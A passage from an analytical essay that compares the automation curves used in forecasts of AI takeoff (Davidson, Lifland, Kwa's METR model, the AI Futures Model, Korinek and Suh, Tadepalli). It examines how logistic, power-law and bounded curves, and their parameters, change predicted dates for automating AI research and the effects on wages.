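The reviewer's complaint about averaging matters more. The brain comparisons only give a lower bound on the gap, because tasks differ in how well they suit machines, as well as in how much larger brains help people do them. If one argument gives a lower bound of 2 OOMs and another gives 5, the combined lower bound is 5, not the average of 3.5. Removing the brain figures raises Davidson's average to 5 OOMs. At his rough pace of half an OOM a year, the extra OOM would add two years to takeoff, before counting any speed-up from AI itself.

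The reviewer thinks the true figure could be higher still. If language tasks span 4 OOMs, and tasks that AI learns by trial and error require another 4, the easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task could be more than 8 OOMs apart. Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things, since the reviewer starts from the easiest task and Davidson from the 20% mark. In Davidson's default table, the easiest and hardest tasks are already 6 OOMs apart. He may also have moved towards the reviewer's view, because the review quotes an estimate of about 4 OOMs for differences between domains, whereas the table in his report gives 5 as the best guess and 8 as plausible.

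Davidson and the reviewer also disagree about how to represent delay. Companies need time to reorganise work around AI, and Davidson uses this as a reason to make the gap smaller. The reviewer accepts that both a delay and a smaller gap would shorten the measured takeoff, but argues that they would produce different dynamics. When AI improves itself faster and faster, growth can become explosive only if the time between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. A smaller gap leaves that condition out, so the reviewer would rather model the delays. Davidson lists the missing delays as a limitation and adjusts his personal forecast by eye, partly to allow for them. His 90th percentile for the length of takeoff is 20 years, compared with 12.5 in the simulations.

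The reviewer also asked where AI research falls in the order of automation. It may be easier to automate than its difficulty for people suggests, because computers can check much of the code and benchmarks make progress easy to measure. Davidson's model has a separate setting for this, and he assumes that tasks in software and hardware research are somewhat easier to automate than those in the wider economy. Allowing for this shortens the median takeoff in his simulations from about 4 years to 3.

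### Steps in the grid and steps in the world

Davidson describes automation as continuous, but a simulation can handle only a finite number of tasks. Each task stands for a slice of the curve, and the whole slice becomes automatable at once.

With 100 equal tasks, the multiplier 1/(1 − f) moves in jumps. It goes from 50 to 100 when AI automates the 99th task, and has no finite value once AI automates the 100th. Some of this behavior depends only on how many tasks the simulation divides the curve into. With the same assumptions about AI, the multiplier reaches 100 before the last task is automated in a simulation with 100 tasks, and 1,000 in one with 1,000 tasks. On Davidson's default curve, automating the last of 100 tasks takes a further 0.046 OOMs of effective compute, or about a month at half an OOM a year. With only 20 tasks, the last one takes five and a half months, and the multiplier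 stays at 20 throughout.

The easiest way to spot such an artefact is to double the number of tasks and rerun the simulation. A finer grid makes the steps smaller, but the multiplier still grows without limit as full automation approaches. On the smooth version of Davidson's curve, it is 4.6 one OOM before full automation and 46 a tenth of an OOM before. Davidson's model tracks how much compute is available to run AI instead of using this formula, so output stays finite when the last task is automated.

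Real capabilities might arrive in steps as well. Davidson gives a toy example with 100 small tasks. Every job needs 90 of them, and employers can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. AI learns the 100 tasks one at a time in random order. On average, a job reaches the 80-task mark when AI has learned about 89 of the 100, and becomes fully automatable only when AI has learned nearly all of them. A steady rise in what AI can do therefore has almost no effect on jobs for a long time, then affects nearly all of them at once. The sudden change comes from how employers bundle tasks, so a finer grid would not remove it.

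Compute can also increase in large steps. Davidson imagines a developer buying most of the output of a leading chip company for a year and training a system with 100 times as much compute as any before it. On his default curve, a jump from 10^32 to 10^34 FLOP would raise the share of tasks AI can perform from 20% to 56% at once, even though the curve is smooth.

New methods are harder to fit into the model. The reviewer's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. They think the usual measures of algorithmic progress, which track the compute needed for a fixed score, miss such changes. They would not have been shocked if a few more such tricks had taken AI to full automation within a few years. If none comes along and Davidson's kind of model is right, they expect a slower takeoff than he does, because the gap is probably larger.

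Davidson can represent some sudden advances with a very small gap, but his rule then also compresses the lower part of the curve. With a gap of 0.5 OOMs, AI goes from automating no tasks to automating all of them within 0.75 OOMs. A user who expects steady progress up to 20% and then a sudden jump would have to change the points by hand.

### Schedules set by hand

An earlier takeoff simulation by the forecaster Eli Lifland uses hand-picked points from the start. His notes, *Pseudocode for the model*, describe a company with ten research teams and a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. The experiments differ in how long they take to design, program, run and analyze, and in their effect on algorithmic efficiency. A team with better research taste draws more experiments at random and runs the most promising one. When the experiment finishes, effective compute rises, and a "manually specified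 schedule" turns the increase into faster work on later experiments.

The schedule gives a speed-up for each stage of research rather than a share of tasks, so it doesn't model how automation raises output. In Davidson's model, the user sets how many tasks AI can do, and the economic equations determine how much that helps. Lifland has to judge the benefit directly, but he can choose a different pattern for each stage. For example, AI might speed up programming long before it speeds up experiment design. An experiment's running time has no speed-up of its own, although better monitoring can shorten it.

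Lifland interpolates between his chosen points in two ways, and the choice of method can matter as much as the points. Suppose programming has a speed-up of 1 (no change) at 10^26 FLOP and 100 at 10^30. At 10^28, a straight line against log compute gives a speed-up of about 50, while a straight line between the logarithms of both quantities gives 10. A reader can't tell from the two points alone which method the simulation uses.

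Lifland set the simulation's constants so that a typical run looks reasonable when AI does none of the research. This checks the pace of ordinary progress, but not whether the speed-ups from AI are right. His notes consider several ways to connect the speed-ups to something measurable. One is to use a model's error in predicting text, which researchers can fit to past data fairly well, but he would still be "making stuff up" when he turned that error into useful research ability. Another is to measure AI against the range of human researchers, but he isn't sure what the scale would mean once AI is better than the best of them, which is where the last few tasks in the schedule would fall.

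## Logistic curves in models of AI research automation

The last row of a table of quantiles gives the compute at which AI can perform every task. A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so choosing one means assuming, whatever its parameters, that no finite amount of compute is enough for the hardest tasks. Two related forecasts of AI research use logistic curves, but only one keeps this feature.

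Kwa's model, which he wrote up in February 2026 for METR (2026), keeps it. The tasks are those of AI research and development, and the share that AI can perform is

f(E) = σ(v × (ln E − ln E_half))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, not the elasticity of substitution, which is also written σ. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can perform half of the tasks, and v, the automation velocity, sets the curve's steepness. The odds of automation are f/(1 − f), the share of tasks AI can perform divided by the share it can't. Each one-unit increase in the natural log of effective compute adds v to the natural log of these odds.

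The curve sits inside a loop. Kwa writes C for computation and S for algorithmic efficiency, which improves at the rate

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, who work on the tasks AI can't do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how much harder each improvement is than the last. Kwa chooses the future paths of L and C himself. The model is a simplification of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

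### What the velocity means in compute

Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other forecasts and from asking people. He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, and notes that the researcher David Rein would start the range at 2.1. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much compute, or about 4.5 to 67 times as much over Kwa's range. The table converts this increase, and those for some later parts of the curve, into OOMs. Only the 73% benchmark comes from Kwa, and the rest is calculated from his formula.

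| Stretch of the curve | OOMs if 1/v = 1.5 | OOMs if 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 90% to 99% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 50% to 99% in total | 3.0 | 8.4 |

On a logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% automation takes a slightly larger increase in log effective compute than going from 50% to 90%. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about the same increase again.

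At its midpoint, Kwa's curve rises by 38 percentage points per OOM at the fast end of the range and 14 at the slow end. GATE's default line rises by 15, and Davidson's default table by about 20 around its middle. Kwa's range includes both of these slopes, though the models cover different sets of tasks and so need not match exactly. The three disagree mostly about the upper part of the curve.

To place E_half, Kwa assumes that AI could perform between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. By his formula, that leaves between 3.0 and 10.4 OOMs to reach 99%. He assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves fivefold a year at the start and computation grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold, or 1.1 OOMs, a year. If that pace held, reaching 99% would take between 2.7 and 9.3 years. The midpoints of both ranges (37.5% automation and 1/v = 2.85) give 6.3 OOMs, which would put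 99% automation in late 2031.

The full model gives a slightly later median date for 99% automation, which is late 2032 in the introduction of METR's note and mid-2032 in its list of observations. Kwa does not explain the difference, and says he puts little weight on the exact date because he hasn't thought much about the parameter values. In most of his simulations, by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level and algorithms are at least 1,000 times as efficient. The upper figure for efficiency is 10 million times in the introduction and 100 million times in the observations.

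Kwa varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random. The median date was delayed most by raising β, which makes software improvements harder to find, and 1/v, which slows automation. From 37.5% automation, each extra unit of 1/v adds 2.2 OOMs to the distance, or about two years at the initial pace. The relative importance of labour and compute in research has much less effect, because both grow quickly in the model.

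He concludes that the median date would move beyond 2036 only if automation were slow and β were high. A β of 0.9, close to the top of his range of 0.3 to 1, gives a median of only 2034. But he also says that 1/v above 3.6 is enough to reach 2036 without a high β, and his range for 1/v extends to 4.2. The case for an earlier date therefore depends a good deal on 1/v, which he chose partly by asking other people.

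### Two reasons for choosing a logistic

Kwa's first reason for using a logistic is that he considers it the simplest function that maps log compute to a share of tasks. Log compute can take any value, but the share has to lie between 0 and 1.

The logistic is not the only simple option. If thresholds were normally distributed over log compute, for instance, the automation curve would also be S-shaped and have only two parameters. The table compares this curve with the logistic and a straight line. All three reach 50% at the same compute, where each has the slope implied by 1/v = 2.85. The entries are OOMs beyond the 50% point.

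| Share of tasks | Straight line | Bell-curve thresholds | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 99.9% | 2.5 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 2.5 | never | never |

These curves would be very hard to tell apart up to 75% automation. The line reaches 100% when the logistic is still at 88%, and the logistic needs another 3.2 OOMs of effective compute to reach 99%. The gap between the two S-curves is small at 90% and large at 99.9%. Kwa's first reason isn't enough to choose between them, although his headline result is a date for 99% automation.

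His second reason is that once AI does more than half of human research, he expects each further unit of progress to automate a constant fraction of the remaining labour. That constant clearance rate rules out both alternatives in the table, because the rate rises sharply towards the end of the straight line and keeps rising with bell-curve thresholds.

On a logistic curve, the clearance rate is v × f. It starts near zero, reaches half of v when AI can perform half of the tasks, and levels off at v. The curve closely matches Kwa's intuition above 90% but only loosely at 50%, where the rate still has to double. He offers no evidence for the intuition beyond its plausibility. One could equally argue that the last tasks remain because they are unusual, in which case the clearance rate would fall.

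### The power law inside the logistic

A line of algebra shows what Kwa's choice implies for Amdahl's multiplier, 1/(1 − f). The odds f/(1 − f) equal (E/E_half)^v. Adding 1 to the odds gives 1/(1 − f), so

1/(1 − f) = 1 + (E/E_half)^v

When effective compute is far above E_half, the 1 in the logistic's denominator is negligible, and the share of tasks left to automate is close to the power law (E_half/E)^v. Each doubling of compute then automates about 37% of the remaining tasks at the fast end of Kwa's range and 15% at the slow end. A tenfold increase automates 78% at the fast end and 42% at the slow end. Kwa describes the logistic as having an exponential tail, which is also correct because he measures along the log axis, and an exponential decline in log compute is a power-law decline in compute.

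A commenter on Kwa's post made nearly this point. They thought a sigmoid in the logarithm of some input was very similar to a power law for the share of tasks AI can't yet automate. They found the power law fairly intuitive as well, and thought several kinds of evidence supported it. But they were uneasy that so many of these models use compute as the input and don't account for the data AI learns from.

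The logistic and the pure power law differ most at lower levels of automation. At E_half, the formula (E_half/E)^v gives a remaining share of 100%, while the logistic gives 50%. When the logistic reaches 99% automation, the two differ by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who chooses a logistic because it looks like a natural S-curve is therefore also assuming, perhaps unintentionally, a power-law tail for the hardest tasks.

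A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so in Kwa's model AI never automates all of AI research. Kwa had to stop his simulations at 99.9999% automation to keep them numerically stable. At that point the multiplier is a million, so the remaining unautomated work limits output very little. It limits output more in the part of the curve that matters for the next decade. If AI got stuck at 95% automation, output could rise only 20-fold.

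Kwa counts this as a deliberately conservative assumption. In the first version of METR's note, he also listed the strict logistic as conservative because it and the lack of a separate model of research skill together prevent capabilities from growing ever faster unless the inputs do too. A day later he removed that wording, and in the revised note he says only that growth happens to slow relative to an exponential under his parameter choices.

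### A ceiling above 100%

The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The model splits AI research into coding and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and applies a logistic curve only to coding. Kwa uses one curve for both because he sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves.

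The curve's other difference is its upper limit, which is above 100%. The default is 105%, so the formula becomes

f(E) = 1.05 × σ(v × (ln E − ln E_mid))

with f held at 1 once it gets there. E_mid is the level at which f is half of the ceiling, or 52.5%. AI can perform every coding task when σ reaches 1/1.05, which means odds of 20 to 1, so the effective compute for full automation is 20^(1/v) times E_mid. With Kwa's range for 1/v, the multiple is about 89 at the fast end (2.0 OOMs) and about 290,000 at the slow end (5.5 OOMs). On an ordinary logistic with the same midpoint and velocity, AI would be able to perform 95% of tasks at that compute, and reaching 99% would take another 1.0 to 2.9 OOMs.

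The 105% ceiling has no direct meaning, since AI can't perform more than all of the tasks, but it cuts off the end of the logistic's tail. Kwa calls the number "somewhat arbitrary". The AI Futures Project defends having a ceiling above 100%, though not this particular value. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which the group considers unrealistic because it expects AI to be able to do all of them eventually.

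The model's first milestone also requires full automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls it the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company building advanced AI. To qualify, the AI working alone on 5% of the company's compute would have to match today's human coders working without AI. If coding tasks are complements and AI can't do some of them, a company with no human coders produces nothing, however fast AI does the rest. An ordinary logistic never reaches full automation, so a model that used one would never produce an Automated Coder.

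A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's latest update raised a related difficulty. A speed-up measured while people are still working doesn't show what would happen if they left, because it multiplies human work, and any multiple of zero is zero. The reader wanted evidence of AI working independently, and thought it should count for much more than speed-ups. This is a fair challenge to the ceiling, which assumes that AI will be able to do the last human tasks at some finite level of compute. We can't infer that from how useful AI is while humans still do those tasks.

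The value of the ceiling matters, as the table shows. The second and third columns give the distance from the midpoint to full automation. The last column gives the share of tasks AI can perform when it is halfway from today's compute to full automation, measured in OOMs, if it can perform 37.5% of tasks today and the compute for full automation is known. This share is the same however far away full automation is.

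| Ceiling | OOMs from midpoint to 100%, if 1/v = 1.5 | OOMs from midpoint to 100%, if 1/v = 4.2 | Share at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101% | 3.0 | 8.4 | 89% |
| 105% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 81% |
| 110% | 1.5 | 4.2 | 76% |

If the velocity is fixed, lowering the ceiling from 110% to 101% doubles the distance to full automation. If the end point is fixed instead, a lower ceiling makes the curve rise earlier and leaves a longer tail, in which AI can do most tasks but not all. For comparison, a straight line would be at 69% at the halfway point.

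In the AI Futures Model, uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to coding, stays finite even when f reaches 1. Tasks can substitute for one another slightly, with an elasticity of one third. When AI first becomes able to do a task, it is only somewhat faster than people, and it improves as effective compute rises beyond the task's threshold. Kwa instead assumes that AI is far faster than people from the start.

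### From time horizons to uplift

A logistic with a ceiling has three parameters: a midpoint, a velocity and the ceiling. In the December 2025 version of the model, one constraint on them came from a forecast of time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. The modellers guessed the time horizon an Automated Coder would need (median around 125 years of human work) and extrapolated the trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it. They set f to 100% at that compute and chose the rest of the curve to match their estimate of present uplift.

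In that version, the curve determined only how much AI would speed up research before the Automated Coder, and therefore how soon the required compute would be reached. It did not affect how much compute was required. Kwa mainly criticized the time horizon forecast, because one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

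Even in this lesser role, the curve's shape affected the forecast. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, was five years later than in the *AI 2027* model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research before the milestone. Part of this difference came from diminishing returns that the old model neglected. Another part came from how the old model interpolated the speed-up between the present and the milestone. Half of that part was due to a bug and half to the choice of interpolation.

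The old method assumed that halfway to the milestone in OOMs, the logarithm of the speed-up would also be halfway between its starting and final values. Suppose AI speeds up work by a factor of 1.1 now and 32 at the milestone. The old method gives a factor of 5.9 at the halfway point. Under Amdahl's law, this method is equivalent to a pure power law. On an ordinary logistic, the speed-up minus 1 grows by a steady percentage, as the identity above shows, so the halfway factor is only 2.8, about half what the old method gives.

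In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to locate the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The other, which the group weights most heavily, uses coding uplift. The user enters the current uplift and how quickly uplift minus 1 is doubling. These two numbers and the assumed shape of the task distribution determine the whole curve, including the compute at which f reaches 100%.

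The model now uses the logistic instead of the time horizon forecast to date full coding automation, so the logistic's ceiling directly affects that date. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, has median estimates of 2 for present uplift and five months for the doubling time. If effective compute grows steadily and uplift follows Amdahl's law, a ceiling of 110% puts full coding automation about 20 months away. A ceiling of 105% gives 23 months, and 101% gives 34. The full model relaxes both assumptions, so its dates would differ, but a lower ceiling should still give a later date. Two forecasters who agree about present uplift and its growth could still be more than a year apart because one of them expects a longer tail.

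The group also offers a simpler calculation, in which uplift minus 1 keeps doubling until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo sets that level at an uplift of 20, which is a little over four doublings, or 21 months, away. In Kwa's formula, uplift minus 1 equals (E/E_half)^v, which grows exponentially in time if effective compute does. The simpler calculation is therefore Kwa's logistic with a threshold added at 95% automation, which corresponds to an uplift of 20.

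Comparing the two also gives a rough check on v. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumes at the start, a five-month doubling time implies a 1/v of about 1.5, the fastest value in his range. If 1/v were 4.2, the doubling time would be 14 months. Some of this gap may exist because Kokotajlo estimated uplift only for coding, which AI may automate faster than the rest of research.

In the full model's median case, uplift is 32 when the Automated Coder arrives. The group expects the true figure is a little lower, since the model leaves out the option of having AI do some coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The group also expects uplift minus 1 to double faster as the milestone approaches. This acceleration comes from the ceiling, because the doubling time would be constant on an ordinary logistic with steady compute growth.

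Since the August update, the model's website has shown the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. The group now doubts that a single quantity of training compute determines what AI can do. In the model, however, the index is a linear function of log effective compute, so a curve that is logistic in one is logistic in the other. The switch does not settle whether the log odds of automation rise linearly with either measure.

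### Bottlenecks against the shape of the curve

Another reader of Kwa's post tested a different part of his model, the assumption that labour and compute can substitute for each other fairly easily in research. Many economists would object that each is a bottleneck for the other. The reader replaced Kwa's formula with one that allows bottlenecks, up to the extreme case in which the scarcer input sets the pace of research. They expected this change to be crucial, but it delayed 99% automation by only perhaps two years.

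To find out why, the reader set β to a trillion, which stops algorithmic progress, and changed nothing else. AI still reached 99% automation by 2045. With algorithms frozen, neither the equation for research progress nor bottlenecks in research can affect the result, which depends only on the assumed growth in computation and the automation curve. The reader concluded that these two drive much of the model, but didn't know how to judge whether the curve was plausible. Kwa agreed that the curve's shape is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

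A rough calculation reproduces the result. Kwa assumes that compute grows by about 5.5 OOMs between January 2026 and 2045. On his logistic, that raises automation from 37.5% to 99% if 1/v is about 2.5, which is within his range. Automation would reach only 92% by 2045 if 1/v were 4.2, and would pass 99.9% if it were 1.5.

The reader didn't try a different kind of curve, but the same arithmetic shows the effect of changing it. With 1/v = 2.85 and algorithms frozen, AI reaches 99% automation in about 2049 on the logistic. On a straight line with the same slope at 50%, it reaches 100% in about 2035. Changing the curve in this simplified version therefore moves the date by about fourteen years, compared with about two years from adding bottlenecks to research.

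## Power-law tails and bounded task difficulty

Kwa's logistic becomes a power law only near the top. Growth economists have used a power law for the whole curve, although they wrote it as a rule about time and left compute out. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suppose that machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year. At 5% a year, the remaining share falls from 100% to about 95%, then 90%, then 86%, and in general

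1 − f = e^(−θt)

Now suppose effective compute grows at a steady rate g, in units of natural log per year. The same rule becomes

1 − f = (E/E_0)^(−k), where k = θ/g

This is a Pareto curve in compute. E_0 is the starting level and k is the tail index, which equals the clearance rate on this curve. A high k means a thin tail, with few very hard tasks. If θ is 5% and compute grows by half an OOM a year, k is 0.04 and each doubling of compute automates 3% of the remaining tasks.

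The yearly rule and the compute rule match only while compute grows steadily. If AI speeds up its own development, the fraction rises each year under the compute rule. The yearly rule keeps the fraction fixed, so it can't represent that feedback.

Aghion and colleagues wanted to explain why US growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, even though machines have been taking over work for two centuries. Under their rule, workers concentrate on fewer tasks at a steady rate. This raises the ceiling on output by θ/(1 − σ) a year, which is 2% in their simulation (σ is again the elasticity of substitution). Labour still earns about two thirds of income when it has almost no tasks left, because those tasks are essential and machine-made goods have become cheap.

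So the case for the rule rests on the steady growth it produces, not on observed rates of automation. Aghion and colleagues write that "currently we do not have adequate knowledge on how to make these assumptions" about the pace of automation. To try to match recent US data, they alternate 30 years of constant-fraction automation with 30 years of none.

They also apply the rule to research. With a fixed number of researchers, technology then grows at a steady rate of θ/((1 − σ)β) a year, where β, as in Kwa's model, measures how much harder each advance is than the last. In their model, explosive growth with complementary tasks requires machines to take over every task.

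### Bounded and unbounded difficulty

Whether machines can ever take over every task depends on whether tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh model both possibilities. Their automation index, I, is the amount of computation in the most demanding task that machines can execute, and it grows exponentially. If difficulty has no limit, they use a Pareto curve:

1 − f = I^(−k)

If the hardest task needs I_max, they use

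1 − f = (1 − ln I/ln I_max)^b

They set b to 1, which makes f a straight line in log compute, as in GATE. A higher b would give a long tail that still ends at a finite level of compute. With b = 3, machines can perform 90% of tasks after 54% of the distance in OOMs and 99% after 78%, so the final 1% takes more than a fifth of the distance.

Korinek and Suh argue that there is a limit on task difficulty because the human brain has finite computing power. If a person can do a task with a finite amount of computation, a machine that copied the method could too. This is a good argument about executing tasks, which is what their index measures. It applies less to the compute needed to train a machine that knows the method, so the limit could be very far away on an axis of training compute.

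Korinek and Suh argue for an unlimited tail partly on social grounds. People may want to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers no matter what machines can do. That is a limit on use rather than on capability, and Korinek and Suh give it a separate curve in an extension of the model.

A bounded curve also involves a strong assumption about the last tasks, because the clearance rate has to rise without limit for the curve to reach 100% at a finite level of compute. On the straight line, the rate is 0.43 when one OOM is left and 4.3 when a tenth of an OOM is left, while on the Pareto curve it is constant.

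Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all starting with machines able to do 61% of tasks, 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, and σ = 0.5. The 20-year and 5-year timelines in the AGI scenarios come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

| Scenario | Curve | Pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up |
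| Baseline AGI | Straight line | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Straight line | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Mixture of the two | Fast at first, then a long tail | Wages collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

Wages collapse before full automation because labour stops being scarce. With 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks (4.6/5.6). Beyond that point, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and they earn only what a machine earns. In the aggressive scenario, f rises by 7.8 percentage points a year, so if capital stayed constant it would reach 82% after 2.7 years, close to the three years in the simulation. In the bout of automation, wages recover because capital keeps growing while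 the long tail slows automation, so labour becomes scarce again.

If capital is plentiful, wages depend heavily on whether the last task is automated. With 99% of tasks automated and σ = 0.5, unlimited capital could push wages to 10,000 times their level without automation. Once every task is automated, wages fall back to that level, however much capital there is.

### How thick the tail has to be

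On the Pareto curve, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital growth. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. The table applies their formulas to several rates of automation, the last just above this limit. The final column assumes that compute doubles every six months, as they report for leading AI systems.

| Remaining tasks automated per year | Time for the remaining share to halve | Long-run wage growth per year | Remaining tasks automated per doubling of compute |
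|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% | 0.5% |
| 9% | 7.7 years | 18% | 4.4% |
| 15% | 4.6 years | 6% | 7.2% |
| Just over 18% | 3.9 years | none | 8.6% |

Faster automation raises wage growth up to a rate of 9% a year, because it puts plentiful capital to work on more tasks. Above 9%, capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation, and wage growth falls. Korinek and Suh state that labour's share of income approaches 100% when the automation rate is between 9% and 18%. That looks like a slip, since wages in that range grow more slowly than output, so labour's share must fall towards zero.

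Korinek and Suh write in the paper that wages rise forever if the tail is "sufficiently thick", but in the abstract on the publisher's site they write that automation must proceed "sufficiently slowly". The second wording is more accurate, because the rate in the first column is k multiplied by the growth rate of compute. A tail that is thick enough when compute doubles every two years may be too thin when compute doubles every six months.

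The business-as-usual tail is very thick by the standards of AI forecasts. Even if compute doubles only every two years, k is 0.03, and going from 90% to 99% automation takes about 35 OOMs, or 230 years. The same step takes 1.6 to 4.4 OOMs on Kwa's logistic. Korinek and Suh's rate of 1% a year covers the whole economy and roughly reproduces the growth of the past century, whereas Kwa's logistic covers only AI research, so the two needn't agree. But we can infer very little about how long the last tenth of tasks will take from the fact that both tails are power laws.

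A thick tail isn't enough to protect wages either. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, because the resource holds back the growth of capital. When they model automated research instead, technology improves so fast that wages rise without limit. Growth can then explode before full automation, but the proof assumes σ = 1, which lets plentiful machine work make up for scarce human work.

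### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Tadepalli keeps tasks complementary and still gets an explosion without full automation. In his model the pace of automation depends on AI progress itself, through the formula

f = 1 − A^(−μ)

A is the level of AI technology. He holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed because he wants to know whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate and keep accelerating, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. Each 1% increase in A shrinks the remaining share by μ% and raises the AI labour that the same chips supply by η%.

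Research output, R, raises A according to

A′ = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

The two limits on research output described earlier apply to R. The total supply of human and AI labour grows as A^η in the long run, and the ceiling set by human-only tasks, L(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)), grows as A^(μ/(1 − σ)). In the long run R grows in line with whichever limit rises more slowly. Putting this into the equation for A′ makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(λm − β), where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). Growth keeps accelerating only if λm is greater than β, which requires both

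λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more tasks, but AI labour grows too slowly and is spread ever more thinly across them. If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labour becomes plentiful, but the tasks that humans still do limit growth. If both hold, A goes to infinity in finite time even though f never reaches 100%. Aghion and colleagues needed full automation for an explosion because they fixed the fraction of tasks automated each year. Tadepalli needs only the share of tasks not yet automated to shrink fast enough as technology improves.

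The capability condition is a condition on the automation curve. If the curve had any other shape, μ would vary and would have to stay high enough along the whole curve. If the curve were bounded, AI would eventually be able to do everything, so only the efficiency condition would remain.

### From task length to the automated share

A has no natural units, so nobody can measure μ directly. Tadepalli gets around this with METR's time horizons, since he already ranks tasks by length and weights them by working hours. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, h, and none that is longer, and that task lengths follow a Pareto curve above some length h_0. The remaining share is then the share of working hours in tasks longer than h:

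1 − f = (share of hours in tasks longer than h_0) × (h/h_0)^(−k)

He estimates k from 96 tasks in METR's suite that skilled people completed under timed conditions. With h_0 at four hours, k is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. His range for k is 0.52 to 1.87, or 30% to 73% per doubling. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that pace continued, AI would go from automating 90% of research work to 99% in about 11 months at k = 1.31, and in 2.3 years at k = 0.52.

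The curve can also be converted to effective compute, which Tadepalli's sources imply has been growing by about 1.2 OOMs a year. At that rate, the remaining share shrinks roughly as E^(−0.9) between 90% and 99%, so going from one to the other takes 1.1 OOMs, less than even the fastest curve in Kwa's range requires.

To test the two conditions, Tadepalli turns each into a ratio that has to exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is λη/β, which over a period of steady growth equals the growth of AI efficiency divided by the growth of research staff. The capability ratio is λμ/((1 − σ)β), or

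k × (software's share of time horizon growth) × (growth of time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × (growth of research staff))

Software's share matters because bigger training runs also lengthen time horizons, and he asks what happens when compute stays fixed. His inputs are below, with growth rates in natural log units per year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
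| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Software's share of time horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

At the baseline values, the efficiency ratio is 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45. Doubling research input shrinks the remaining share by a factor of about 2.5. Because the tasks are complements, that raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold.

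Tadepalli then draws all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The capability ratio lies between 0.60 and 8.22 in 95% of draws and exceeds 1 in 85%. Its median is only 2.01, because the baseline values of k and σ are towards the high end of their ranges. The efficiency ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52 and exceeds 1 in 56% of draws. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of draws.

He says this 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover published evidence, much of which is noisy and comes from different periods. The model also leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. And it has no separate role for AI that chooses research directions better than any human, though such AI could make an explosion more likely.

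Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning k would remove only 2%. The tail may still matter more than this suggests, because the curve is a power law in every draw, so the 2% leaves out any uncertainty about whether a power law is the right form.

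### What a constant clearance rate assumes

Under a power law, the chance that the next OOM of progress automates a task doesn't depend on how much progress has already failed to automate it. The chance is the same for a task still out of AI's reach after one OOM and a task still out of reach after six.

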